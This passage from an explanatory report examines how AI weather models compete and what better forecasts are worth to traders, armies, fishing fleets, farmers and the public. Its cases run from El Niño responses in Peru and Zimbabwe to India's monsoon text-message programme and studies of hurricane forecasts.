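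The model also learns from weather stations, ships and buoys. In places with few observations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, its predictions were at first strongly biased. The team corrected most of this by adding 2,000 artificial station readings to every hour of training data, with values taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's more recent output. When ECMWF was about to upgrade its forecasting system in May 2026, Google trained the model on experimental output from the new version, going back to January, to prepare it for the analyses it would receive. Images from public agencies' satellites have made Google less dependent on ECMWF for the most recent hours, but ECMWF still supplies the global analysis.

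### How fast rivals catch up

The first wave of AI weather models came from technology companies. Nvidia presented FourCastNet in 2022, and papers on Huawei Cloud's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in 2023. Many of the teams had no meteorologist, according to Martin and Lin, and all three models were trained on ECMWF's ERA5 dataset. ECMWF already had the data, the daily analysis and the forecasters. It lacked the method, but the companies published it, and by February 2025, three years after FourCastNet, ECMWF was running its own AI model every day.

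The US National Weather Service was still researching and testing AI models with partners at the time of the 2025 WMO panel. By October 2026, a public American AI ensemble was running, as the Isaias comparison showed.

More recent models have held their lead for less time. Google's paper on GenCast appeared in *Nature* in 2025. By January 2026 a competitor, ATLAS-SI, had errors similar to GenCast's on 46 long-lived storms from 2020, according to *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026). ATLAS-SI predicted the storms' tracks better than GenCast beyond 80 hours, but their intensity slightly worse after six days.

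The best evidence of how far ECMWF lags behind Google comes from six weeks of live forecasts in July and August 2026. Rasp and colleagues found ECMWF's newest AI ensemble roughly level with Google's WeatherNext 2 on temperature at weather stations, and slightly worse on wind. Google had published WeatherNext 2 a little over a year earlier, which suggests a lag of about a year.

Upper-air results suggest a longer delay. WeatherNext 3's upper-air forecasts were about 10 per cent better than those of ECMWF's ensemble in the first week. Rasp and colleagues equate a 5 per cent improvement with about six hours of lead time, and Google needed a little over a year to gain that much over WeatherNext 2. At that rate, 10 per cent would be about 12 hours of lead time, or about two years of progress. The test was short, Google ran it, and WeatherNext 2 was at a disadvantage because its training data did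 not include ECMWF's upgraded system. Even so, one to two years is a reasonable working estimate of the delay.

The delay does not by itself determine how large the lead is, because the leader keeps improving. A simple approximation is

lead in hours ≈ hours of lead time the leader gains per year × years by which rivals trail

Before AI, forecasts gained about one day of lead time per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so a rival three years behind would have trailed by about seven hours. If the leader now gains six hours a year and the rival is only one year behind, the gap is six hours. Even if rivals copy faster, the gap may stay about as wide as long as the leader also improves faster.

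Google has made its own work easier to copy. In August 2026 it released the weights of WeatherNext 2 and the cyclone model, a month before it launched their successor. On 13 November it made public two datasets behind WeatherNext 3, a global rainfall record and a set of combined satellite images (Google DeepMind, *PARDIG & SatWeave*, 2026). Google's lead now depends largely on how quickly it can produce the next model. A company with exclusive observations could stay ahead for longer, because rivals who copied its method would still lack the observations.

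## What a better forecast is worth to its holder

A lead of six or twelve hours is valuable only if its holder can act on it. In the simplest case, the holder's action affects nobody else. Suppose a builder has a half-finished roof and can secure it for $20,000 a week. A storm that hits the unsecured roof does $100,000 of damage, and such storms come in one week out of ten. Meteorologists have used the cost-loss model to analyse decisions like this since the early twentieth century, as Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*.

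Securing the roof costs an amount C whatever the weather does. Leaving it alone costs the loss L if the storm comes, which is qL on average when the probability of a storm is q. The builder should therefore protect when

q > C ÷ L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio, which is 20 per cent here. If the forecast probability is 15 per cent, the expected damage is $15,000, so taking the risk is cheaper. If it is 30 per cent, the expected damage is $30,000, so the builder should pay for protection.

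Without a forecast, the builder knows only that the chance of a storm in any week is 10 per cent, so he never takes precautions and loses $10,000 a week on average. Suppose a public forecast gives a yes or no each week. It predicts 60 per cent of the storms and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the quiet weeks. For a private forecast, the figures are 80 and 3 per cent.

| Average weekly expense | No forecast | Public forecast | Private forecast | Perfect forecast |
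|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the roof before a storm | $0 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Securing it needlessly | $0 | $900 | $540 | $0 |
| Storm damage | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total | $10,000 | $6,100 | $4,140 | $2,000 |

The private forecast is worth $1,960 a week to this builder. It saves $5,860 compared with having no forecast, but the free public forecast already provides most of that saving. If the public forecast becomes as accurate as the private one, the private one will be worth nothing to the builder, even though its own accuracy hasn't changed.

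To compare forecasts and users, Richardson divides the saving by the saving from a perfect forecast:

value = (expense without a forecast − expense with it) ÷ (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect one)

By this measure the public forecast has a value of 49 per cent and the private one 73 per cent.

### Why the value differs from user to user

A builder who can secure a similar roof for $2,000 should do so every week and ignore both forecasts. Relying on the public forecast would cost an average of $4,210 a week, and relying on the private one $2,214, because every missed storm costs $100,000. If protection costs $70,000, relying on the public forecast again costs more than using no forecast, but the private one saves $510 a week. The private forecast is worth $1,960, nothing or $510, depending on the price of protection.

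For many users, protection costs far less than the loss it prevents. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users need probabilities, because an orchard owner may want to act on a 5 per cent chance of frost, which would be a "no" in a yes-or-no forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an AI ensemble. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. For unusually strong winds, neither had any value seven or more days ahead.

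Richardson also calculated that most users gain little from expanding an ensemble beyond about 50 members, but that for rare events, users with low cost-loss ratios may benefit from several hundred. Google's 1,000 hurricane scenarios are therefore probably worth most to people who can protect themselves cheaply against a disaster.

Standard skill scores don't show these differences. Richardson notes in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that the Brier skill score equals the average value for users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since real ratios seem to cluster near the bottom of that range, the model with the best score can still be the wrong choice for an orchard owner.

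Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found that the weather model with better scores on the usual measures did not reliably give better decisions. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on three kinds of simulated decision. Farmers decided whether to protect plants from frost, towns decided whether to start heat protection, and wind farms chose how much power to promise for later delivery, paying a penalty if they produced less. In each case a program chose the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. The researchers then added up the resulting costs and checked whether they matched what the forecast had led the user to expect. The ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig invented plausible costs because they could find no published ones, so a company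 would have to repeat the test with its own.

The value of a longer lead time also depends on the user. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) examined electricity companies that send out repair crews before a storm. The peak value of an AI forecast fell only from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead. The assumptions about outages mattered much more. With the central estimates, the break-even cost of staging crews was $1,546 per county per day. It rose to $15,457 assuming that lost power costs $5,000 per megawatt-hour and that early staging speeds up repairs by half.

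All these calculations assume that only the average expense matters. If a single $100,000 loss would bankrupt a builder, the builder should pay for protection even at some probabilities below 20 per cent.

### Profit without a larger harvest

A trader can profit from a forecast at other people's expense, whereas the builder can secure a roof without making anyone else's less safe. Suppose a crop will sell after the harvest for either 5 or 15 a unit, depending on the weather, with equal probability. Growers who don't know which price to expect sell in advance for 10. A trader who knows that the price will be 15 buys at 10 and gains 5 a unit, and the growers forgo the same amount. If he knows that the price will be 5, he can promise delivery at 10, buy the crop later for 5, and again gain 5 a unit. His forecast doesn't change the size of the harvest in either case.

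In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) built a general argument on cases of this kind. He used "foreknowledge" to mean information that nature will eventually reveal to everyone, and his example was the weather. In his model, every person has 100 units of corn today and will have 200 next year if conditions are good, or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to a unit of next year's corn. A claim that pays out only in good conditions costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and one that pays out only in bad conditions costs 0.5.

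A person who alone knows that conditions will be good can sell their claims to 80 bad-year units for 40 and use the money to buy claims to 133 more good-year units, ending up with 333 units instead of 200. But if everyone learns the same thing, the price of a good-year claim immediately jumps to 0.5, and each person ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. One person would therefore pay a lot to be the only one with the forecast, even though the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

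The result changes if growers can still adjust. In the earlier example, where the crop will sell for 5 or 15, growers might be able to produce four more units at a cost of 12 each. At an expected price of 10, they won't produce them. If they learn that the price will be 15, they will, and the total gain to society is 3 per unit, or 12 in all. A trader with the same forecast who secretly buys 100 units at 10 makes 500. A forecast can thus have some social value and still bring its holder a profit many times larger, mostly at the expense of others. The losers may even be people who never trade, as in the Peruvian fishery.

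Growers will not make the extra units unless they get the news in time, and Hirshleifer showed that even an informed grower may not make them. In his model, each person can invest one unit of today's corn in a crop that adds 25 units only in a good year or one that adds 24 units only in a bad year. At the original prices, the bad-year corn is worth 12 and the good-year corn 7.5. If only one person knows that the year will be good, that person still invests in bad-year corn and sells the claims to people who don't know, though the claims will turn out to be worthless. A public forecast would change the prices, and everyone would switch to good-year corn.

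Private profit can also lead people to spend too much on forecasting. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5 to society. Several owners may still pay for the race together if each is convinced their own horse is the fastest and expects to win bets on it. Traders who each believe they have the best weather model may likewise spend more on models than society gains from them.

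Publishing a forecast can leave people worse off. If everyone learns which valley will flood before its residents can insure against it, the residents can no longer share the risk with anyone. Hirshleifer found that in a pure exchange economy, where people trade goods but don't produce them, cautious people would pay to keep such news from coming out before they had traded.

### What prices reveal

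Hirshleifer's informed person could buy at the old price because one person's purchases were too small to move it, but a large trader's purchases do. If they push the price of the crop from 10 to 12, a grower who sees the rise can infer that somebody expects a shortage and may decide to produce more.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) is the standard analysis of this effect. In its model, traders can pay for a forecast of an asset's return or just watch the asset's price. Traders with the forecast buy when it predicts a high return and sell when it predicts a low one, so the price reveals part of what they know. The price cannot reveal everything, because then nobody would pay for the forecast. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and the first trader to buy the forecast would profit from it.

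The market settles between these extremes. Random changes in supply also move the price, so people who only watch it cannot tell exactly what the informed traders know. More traders buy the forecast until doing so pays no better than watching the price. When some traders have the forecast and others do not, the balance is

variance of the return given the price ÷ variance of the return given the forecast = e^(2ac)

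Here c is the cost of the forecast and a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.1, traders who only watch the price face a variance about 22 per cent higher than those who bought the forecast. If the forecast is cheaper, this gap is smaller and the price reveals more.

This answers part of Hirshleifer's objection, because trading profits pay for the forecasts and people who can still adjust learn some of the information from the price. But the profit depends on how far the price will move, while the benefit to everyone depends on what people can still change, so the two need not be equal. News of a drought can change a harvest if it reaches the market before planting, but a forecast that a trader gets twenty minutes before everyone else mostly changes who makes the money.

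### Orange juice and the few days that matter

Frozen orange juice offers an unusually clean test of how prices respond to weather because, according to Roll's *Orange Juice and Weather* (1984), more than 98 per cent of American production came from central Florida. Roll compared the price of orange juice futures, which are contracts for later delivery, with the official temperature forecasts. He found a "statistically significant relation" between price changes and the forecasts' later errors (quoted by the Economics Network). The price therefore contained some information about Florida's temperature that the public forecast lacked, as one would expect if some traders had better forecasts.

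Weather surprises nevertheless explained only between 1 and 4 per cent of the variation in Roll's price changes. Later writers took this as a sign that prices often move for no good reason. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, found a simpler explanation. An unexpected drop from −1°C to −4°C can devastate the orange crop, whereas a drop from 27°C to 10°C does no damage. Once they allowed for this, temperature explained about half of the price variation around freezing. Two thirds of the winter's price variation occurred on the 4.5 per cent of winter days with freezing temperatures.

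For a trader, then, a better model may be worth a great deal if it improves forecasts for a few cold nights, but almost nothing if it is only slightly better on an average day. A better forecast is also very valuable on the day in mid-October when the US Department of Agriculture issues its first estimate of the orange harvest. The same study found that more than 40 per cent of the autumn's price variation occurred on that day, so it matters that everyone gets such a report at the same moment.

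### Weather teams in the energy markets

In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that hedge funds were competing for meteorologists. They had hired 23 per cent more weather experts in 2024 than in 2023, according to the recruitment firm Proco Group. The best earned between $750,000 and $1 million, compared with a median salary of about $93,000 for American atmospheric scientists. Some funds make their scientists sign agreements not to publish their findings.

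Citadel, one of the largest funds, had about two dozen weather specialists. Its commodities business had brought in about $4 billion or more a year for three years, mostly from natural gas. Even if every specialist earned $1 million, their pay would be about 0.6 per cent of one year's income, so the forecasts would need to contribute only a little to cover it. The income does not show how much they contributed, because the business also depends on skilled traders, capital and knowledge of pipelines and storage. Ramsey Stephan of DV Energy told Bloomberg that applying a great forecast to trading "requires its own unique skill".

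A forecast that everyone has gives no advantage, however accurate it is. In October 2026, US natural gas prices fell by more than 15 per cent in a week as forecasts pointed to a mild start to the winter. Hedge funds built up their largest bets on falling prices since records began in 2013, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds build record US natural gas shorts on mild winter forecasts*. By then, the price already reflected much of the expected warmth. The next large profit might go to whoever foresaw a cold spell first, because funds that had bet on lower prices would have to buy contracts quickly, pushing prices up. A winter storm had raised prices in this way in late January, when money managers cut such bets by more than 53,000 contracts in one week.

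Traders can profit by predicting the official forecast itself, because so many other traders react to it. Suppose gas trades at 3.00 and a trader, using her own model, expects the next official forecast to be colder than the last. She buys now, sells at 3.10 when the new forecast comes out, and keeps the profit even if the cold weather never arrives.

Traders can use a fast AI forecast as an early estimate of what a slower physics-based model will show. ECMWF's first operational AI model generates a raw forecast in three minutes, while its physics-based model takes 30, according to Bloomberg's *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded* (2025). Dan Harding, a meteorologist at the weather company MetDesk, says the outlook for the next two weeks is "what the markets move on most". Daniel Borup, who heads the Danish trading firm InCommodities, says more frequent updates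 help his company "distribute energy better". That may be true, because a grid operator with an earlier warning of a cold spell can arrange for more electricity. But many traders have access to ECMWF's model, so the advantage goes to whoever reacts first or runs a better model between its updates.

In electricity markets, good weather information can matter more than the best model for predicting prices and output. *EnergyBench* (2026) ran daily forecasts for European power markets and recorded them before the daily auction closed. Over the first 32 days, the AI model Chronos-2's error was about half as large with weather information as without it. For wind and solar power, grid operators' pre-auction forecasts were still the best, and the leading single AI models had errors 16 to 22 per cent larger. The trial was short, but it suggests that private traders do not always have the best forecast.

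Weather is also only one of the things a trader must predict. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams forecast the output of a large British wind farm and of solar panels in eastern England. For three months, the teams also submitted daily bids to sell that power, and the organisers calculated how much each team would have earned. Both the forecast and the bidding strategy affected revenue. On 23 March, the wind farm stopped for seven hours because electricity prices had fallen below zero, and no team predicted the shutdown.

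Public information can also be an advantage if others fail to read it. Before the contest, a cable fault had reduced how much power the wind farm could deliver. Its owner had to report the fault publicly, but neither the organisers nor the teams were watching the notices, and the contest had to start again.

### Selling forecasts of general events

Forecasting companies now use AI to predict elections, wars and company results. Their systems usually combine a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The founder of one start-up told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Another start-up was beating the stock market by 25 per cent with investments chosen so that a general rise or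 fall in the market would not affect them.

Turning $35 into $2 million takes nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Nobody can keep that up for long, because every bet needs someone to take the other side, and takers are much easier to find for $1,000 than for $100 million. Luck could also explain the result, since founders whose programs lost their first $35 are less likely to talk about it at a conference. Alexander thinks luck is unlikely because the second founder's company had beaten two betting exchanges by similar margins.

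A company with such a system can trade on its forecasts or sell them. Hirshleifer expected selling to be potentially far more profitable, because a trader can bet only as much money as he has. But anyone can claim to know the future, so buyers need proof. Public contests such as the Metaculus Cup can supply some of it. Once clients trade on the forecasts, prices also adjust and the same information earns less.

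The lead over cheaper alternatives may also be short. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts general models only about six months behind specialised companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Before these systems existed, hiring a team of top human forecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. Cheaper forecasts should, by Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, make prices more informative and leave less profit for each trader.

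Buyers who do not trade may benefit from a better forecast for longer. A city that wants to know how many school places it will need is in the same position as the builder, because its better decision leaves nobody else worse off. But many such buyers need conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if they take a certain step. Alexander lists these among the tasks on which researchers do not yet know how well AI forecasters perform.

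### Weather as a military secret

A trader who forecasts a price rise wants everyone else to learn the forecast once he has bought, because the news will raise the price. An army at war never wants the enemy to learn its forecast, because part of its gain comes from the enemy's ignorance.

When the Second World War began in September 1939, Britain stopped broadcasting weather forecasts to the public and sent its observations in code. Weather in western Europe usually comes from the Atlantic, so Germany lost the reports it needed most. It tried to replace them with observations from aircraft, submarines and hidden weather stations in the Arctic. In October 1943, a German submarine crew set up an automatic station on the coast of Labrador, in what is now Canada.

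When the Allies planned the Normandy landings for 5 June 1944, they had more weather observations from the Atlantic than the Germans did. Their forecasters advised General Eisenhower to postpone the invasion because of bad weather, then predicted a short improvement for 6 June. German commanders thought the weather too rough for a landing, and Field Marshal Rommel had gone home for his wife's birthday. The forecast helped the Allies choose a day when their boats could cross, which would have been useful even if the Germans had known it too. Because the Germans didn't know it, the Allies also gained surprise. The defenders might have been ready if the forecast had been published.

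Secrecy could also hurt people on the holder's own side. In July 1943, a hurricane struck the Texas coast near Galveston and Houston with little public warning and killed 19 people. Ships in the Gulf of Mexico were keeping radio silence because of German submarines, so American forecasters had fewer observations. Wartime censorship then limited what they could tell people in the storm's path.

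## Who gains and who loses when a forecast reaches people unevenly

The people on the Texas coast suffered in 1943 because the warning hardly reached them. A forecast can also hurt people who misread it or cannot afford to act on it, and people who never hear it but depend on somebody who did.

One way to identify who gains and who loses is to list everyone exposed to the event, whether or not they follow forecasts. For a drought, the list includes the farmer, the labourer who weeds the field, the bank that lends money for seed, the grain dealer and the family in town that buys maize. The next step is to establish, for each of them, whether and how early the forecast reaches them, whether they understand it as the forecaster meant it, what they can still change, and who would lose if they changed it. A farmer who sows a hardier variety takes nothing from anyone else. But Hirshleifer's trader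 gains what the growers forgo, and a bank that refuses loans because of a drought forecast protects itself at the farmers' expense.

Peru and Zimbabwe both faced these questions in 1997, when a strong El Niño developed. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and changes rainfall in many parts of the world. Forecasters can often predict one months ahead, so both countries had time to prepare.

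### The Peruvian anchovy fishery

Cold, nutrient-rich water normally rises off the coast of Peru and feeds plankton, which anchovies eat. Factories turn the anchovies into fishmeal for animal feed. During an El Niño, the winds that bring up the cold water weaken, the sea warms and the anchovies decline. *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño* (Orlove and Tosteson, 1999) reports that the catch peaked in 1970 and had fallen to less than an eighth of that by 1973, an El Niño year, although the fleet had also grown too large.

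The first forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño, made in December 1996, mostly pointed to a weak or moderate event. By April it was well under way, yet the fleet was still landing large catches because the anchovies had crowded into the last pools of cool water near the shore. If officials believe a forecast of further warming in that situation, they will want to stop the fishing while there are still fish to save, but companies that believe the same forecast may want to catch as much as possible before the closure.

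Scientists and officials at Peru's fisheries ministry and the Peruvian Marine Institute, which advises it, disagreed at first about how serious the El Niño would be. Growing public awareness of El Niño and forecasts of further warming strengthened the position of those who wanted fishing restrictions. The usual August closure began several weeks early and had no end date.

Fishing companies then pressed the ministry to reopen the fishery. Their own research institute, which the industry funded entirely, predicted a much milder El Niño. Orlove and Tosteson call its evidence "scanty" and its readings of NOAA's data "implausible". In late October, scientists from the region and abroad met in Lima at the Pacific South America Climate Outlook Forum. They rejected the institute's prediction and agreed that El Niño would remain strong from December to March.

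The ministry let the fleet fish again that month, but with a limit of 1.5 million tonnes. The annual catch had exceeded 7 million tonnes from 1993 to 1996. The ministry closed the fishery in early January, before the fleet had reached that limit, and most of the coast stayed closed for nearly all of 1998.

Farmers on Peru's north coast were worse served. Rice does well there in warm, wet years and cotton in cool, dry ones, so growers need a forecast before they plant. Their main source, the Peruvian Geophysical Institute, predicted that rainfall in early 1998 would not be above normal. The rains were very heavy, and the institute lost its standing with the public.

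President Alberto Fujimori did not rely on any of these agencies. His advisers read the websites of international agencies, and he put money into flood defences, mostly in a few cities with many voters. Civil defence officials assumed that the floods would hit the same places as in 1983, so they protected the north coast but not the Ica valley, farther south, which flooded. Zapata, Broad and Glantz (2000), in *Impacts of the 1997-98 El Niño Event in Peru*, credited the government with responding quickly to the forecast but found that it had neglected the northern businesses that El Niño hit hardest.

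Orlove and Tosteson are only partly convincing when they conclude that Peru lost more than it gained from having several agencies with competing forecasts. A single agency would have spared the president the quarrel, but if it had been the Geophysical Institute, the whole country might have prepared for a weak El Niño.

Whether the forecast benefited Peru depends on whose welfare counts. The closure left companies without their catch and crews and factory workers without work, but it improved the chance of fish in later years. An official who counts only this year's exports will judge it a loss, while one who counts the people who will be fishing in ten years may judge it a gain. A forecast of a poor season also gives a company a reason to lay off its crews early and a bank a reason to stop lending to the company. If the crews heard the forecast when the company and the bank did, they could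 at least look for other work.

By 2026, with another El Niño strengthening, many companies had prepared for a lost season by spreading their debts over longer periods and building up cash in 2024 and 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Peruvian fishing companies banking on better financial preparation*. The head of their trade association expected the recovery "probably" in 2028. Deckhands usually can't borrow enough to get through two bad years, as a company can by offering its ships as security.

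### Zimbabwe's unplanted fields

In September 1997, forecasters from southern Africa and abroad met in Zimbabwe to agree on a single forecast for the coming season. For January to March, the main growing months, they gave Zimbabwe a 50 per cent chance of below-normal rain, 35 per cent of near-normal and 15 per cent of above-normal. In *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*, Anthony Patt writes that the media then reported "the mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their land, some by choice and some because they could not get credit.

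Forecasters usually define the three categories so that each occurs in a third of years. The forecast had therefore raised the chance of poor rains from one in three to one in two, which was useful to know, but drought was still far from certain. People who relied on the newspapers instead of the probabilities prepared as if disaster were almost certain.

Patt describes the rains as near normal, whereas Orlove and Tosteson put them at 70 to 75 per cent of average. The two accounts probably cover different months. Patt refers to January to March, when two of the three months were wetter than usual, while Orlove and Tosteson's figure covers the whole season, which included a very dry December and an almost rainless April. Neither outcome shows the forecast was wrong, because it gave every rainfall category a real chance.

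Zimbabwe's roughly 4,500 commercial farmers, most of European origin, held about 40 per cent of the farmland, in the wetter regions. They read about El Niño in their union's magazine, and some looked at foreign forecasts online. They planted early, switched to drought-tolerant crops, stored fodder and suffered little damage. Communal farmers, who worked mostly dry and infertile land, planted 20 to 30 per cent less than usual, and their yields fell by about 40 per cent.

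If the fields that farmers left empty would have yielded as much as the ones they planted, they lost between 12 and 18 per cent of a normal harvest by not planting them. They saved some seed and labour, which reduces the loss. But the forecast also caused part of the fall in yields, because it led farmers to switch to hardier varieties and use less fertiliser, and banks to lend less. The true loss could therefore be above or below that range.

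The banks feared that farmers would be unable to repay loans, so a farmer who understood the probabilities perfectly and wanted to plant every field might still have had no money for seed. A loan guarantee might have helped that farmer, but more information about probabilities would not have.

Withholding the forecast would also have been risky. In 1991, Zimbabwe's government kept exporting maize after repeated warnings that stocks were low. Drought followed, and the government had to spend $340 million to import as much grain as it had sold for a quarter of that. Some observers told Orlove and Tosteson's sources that Zimbabwe's weather department had also pressed the regional drought centre to weaken and delay its drought forecasts until the government was ready to act.

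### Choosing a monsoon forecast for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, explain how the forecasting models were chosen. India's best-known monsoon forecast predicts when the rains will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. But a farmer hundreds of kilometres north needs to know when steady rain will begin locally, because seed that germinates in an early shower can die in the dry weeks that follow.

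The researchers therefore scored the models on that local date. They defined it as the start of the first five-day wet spell typical of the local rainy season, and tied it to the monsoon's usual arrival date in Kerala to screen out false starts. They measured the average error in days and how often a model missed the onset or predicted it much too early. A forecast that is much too early can hurt a poor farmer more than a large average error, because planting too early can destroy the whole crop. They compared the models with the average onset date of past years, which many farmers already know.

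The monsoon arrives once a year, so the years from 2019 to 2024 gave only six test cases for each place. The researchers added the years from 1965 to 1978, which came before most of the models' training data. They tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based one, and the ministry's programme used two of them.

| AI model | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS | Used | Quick to run, with useful skill and few missed onsets |
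| Google's NeuralGCM | Used | The same, with some skill up to about 20 days ahead |
| Google's GenCast | Rejected | About 100 times as much computing, too slow to test on many past years |
| Google's GraphCast | Rejected | Too little skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | Rejected | In some summers it predicted no onset at all |
| FuXi-S2S | Rejected | No public weights, so the team could not run it in time |

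GenCast was at least as accurate as the others on most measures over the 20 test years, so it might well have won a contest on average error. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors in central India were about two days smaller than the reference forecast's. Beyond 15 days, most models did little better than the average date. The ensembles were also overconfident, so the programme corrected the probabilities by blending the two models with historical rainfall records.

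In 2025, the monsoon reached southern India very early, then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer in central India who heard that the rains had come early to Kerala might have sown at once. Both models, starting from conditions on 20 May, had predicted heavy late-May rain in the south, then nearly three dry weeks across much of central India.

This was a good result in a hard year, but it covers only one year, and some of the people who judged the forecasts had helped to select them. The programme also left out areas where dry spells often follow the onset or where the onset date varies greatly over short distances. Farmers there received no forecast because an unreliable one could have harmed them, the opposite of what happened in Zimbabwe.

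### What farmers do with a forecast

A forecast can be correct without helping farmers. The National Academies' *Making Climate Forecasts Matter* (1999) argued that most farmers in India's semi-arid areas would gain nothing from knowing when the monsoon would start, because they could not begin any farm work before it did.

In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, into three groups. One received a forecast of the monsoon's onset, one received insurance linked to the weather, and one received neither. Random assignment matters because farmers who seek out forecasts are probably richer and better educated than those who do not, and would do better even without a forecast.

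The forecast, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, came about 40 days before the onset. That was early enough for farmers to change how much land they planted, which crops they chose and whether they invested outside farming. The existing onset forecast came about 14 days ahead and covered only Kerala, according to slides by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024). The Potsdam forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years and in about 73 per cent of years in a fifty-year test on past data, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. A forecast that is right 73 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row. Unless the method has improved, a farmer should expect it to fail in about one year in four.

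The effect depended on what each farmer had expected. A forecast that the rain will arrive on 20 June is bad news to a farmer who expected it on 10 June and good news to one who expected it on 30 June. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* reports that farmers who got bad news planted substantially less land and spent less on some inputs, while those who got good news spent more. The insurance also led optimistic farmers to invest more, but a University of Chicago summary says it "does not guide smarter choices", since it pays out after a bad season and doesn't warn farmers beforehand.

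These changes affected the farmers' harvests and well-being, so the pessimism of 1999 was wrong for this group. The experiment is weaker evidence about a programme for 38 million people. The 250 villages grow too little to move prices much, but if millions of farmers plant the same crop in response to the same forecast, its price may fall. Farmers who plant less land after bad news may also hire fewer labourers, who have no land of their own and so can't adapt by changing what they plant.

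### Whether cheap models close the gap between rich and poor regions

A seven-day temperature forecast in a high-income country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income one, according to work by Linsenmeier and Shrader cited in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a comparison of ECMWF's AI model with its physics-based one, in which the AI model was better overall but the improvement was larger in richer and more densely populated regions.

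The training data is the likely cause. Where there are few weather stations and balloons, ERA5 depends more heavily on the physics-based model that fills the gaps, and an AI model trained on it learns that model's mistakes. Rain is a particular problem because ERA5 computes it instead of taking it from measurements. Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training favours well-observed regions because they dominate the error it is meant to reduce. This is less convincing because ERA5 has a value for every point on the globe, so errors over the Congo count too, although the values there are less reliable.

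The opposite claim is that AI will make good forecasts more widely available because the models need little computing power to run. Masiwal and colleagues argue that a weather service without a supercomputer can now run several models, test them on its own records and adapt them to local decisions. Mozaffari and colleagues reply that only 32 countries host the very large data centres that serious use of AI requires. Their objection is strong for training a new global model but weaker for running an existing one, since some fit on a single chip.

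A region can get better forecasts and still fall further behind. Suppose the average temperature error falls from 2.0°C to 1.6°C in a rich region and from 3.0°C to 2.7°C in a poor one. Both regions have better forecasts, but the gap between them has grown from 1.0°C to 1.1°C. The improvement matters more to a farmer in the poor region deciding when to sow, while the gap matters more to a grain dealer there who trades against a company in the rich region.

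The Indian programme shows that cheap models can help poor farmers, but India had advantages that many countries lack. A fixed network of 1,380 stations has recorded its rainfall since 1901, so the researchers could check the models against decades of local measurements. A country with few gauges can run the same models but still not know whether they work there.

Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the Indian study, warn in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that cheap models will produce many bad forecasts as well as good ones. For instance, several leading AI models predict drizzle on days that turn out dry. This barely changes their average error, but a farmer who needs a dry day to harvest may be told there are hardly any. If ministries cannot tell good forecasts from bad, they may give the contract to the cheapest supplier, and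 farmers who lose a crop because of a bad forecast may ignore a better one later.

They propose a shared set of tests that would require suppliers to compare their forecasts with free models, report false alarms and check whether farmers understand the messages. Someone who reads "90 per cent chance of rain", for example, may expect heavy rain and pay for flood protection. The tests would help most where officials have nobody to do these checks for them. In 1999 the National Academies expected useful forecasts to reach the wealthiest and best-educated people first, and a cheaper model does not by itself change that.

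### What better public forecasts save

The largest estimates of what forecasts are worth to society come from the United States. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), the economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik studied major hurricanes since 2005. People spent more on protection when forecasters predicted stronger winds, and damage and rebuilding costs were higher when forecasts underestimated the wind. They estimated that better forecasts since 2007 had cut the total cost of a hurricane, including spending on protection, by 19 per cent, or about $5 billion per storm on average. The average saving from one storm is more than the federal government spends on all weather forecasting in a year.

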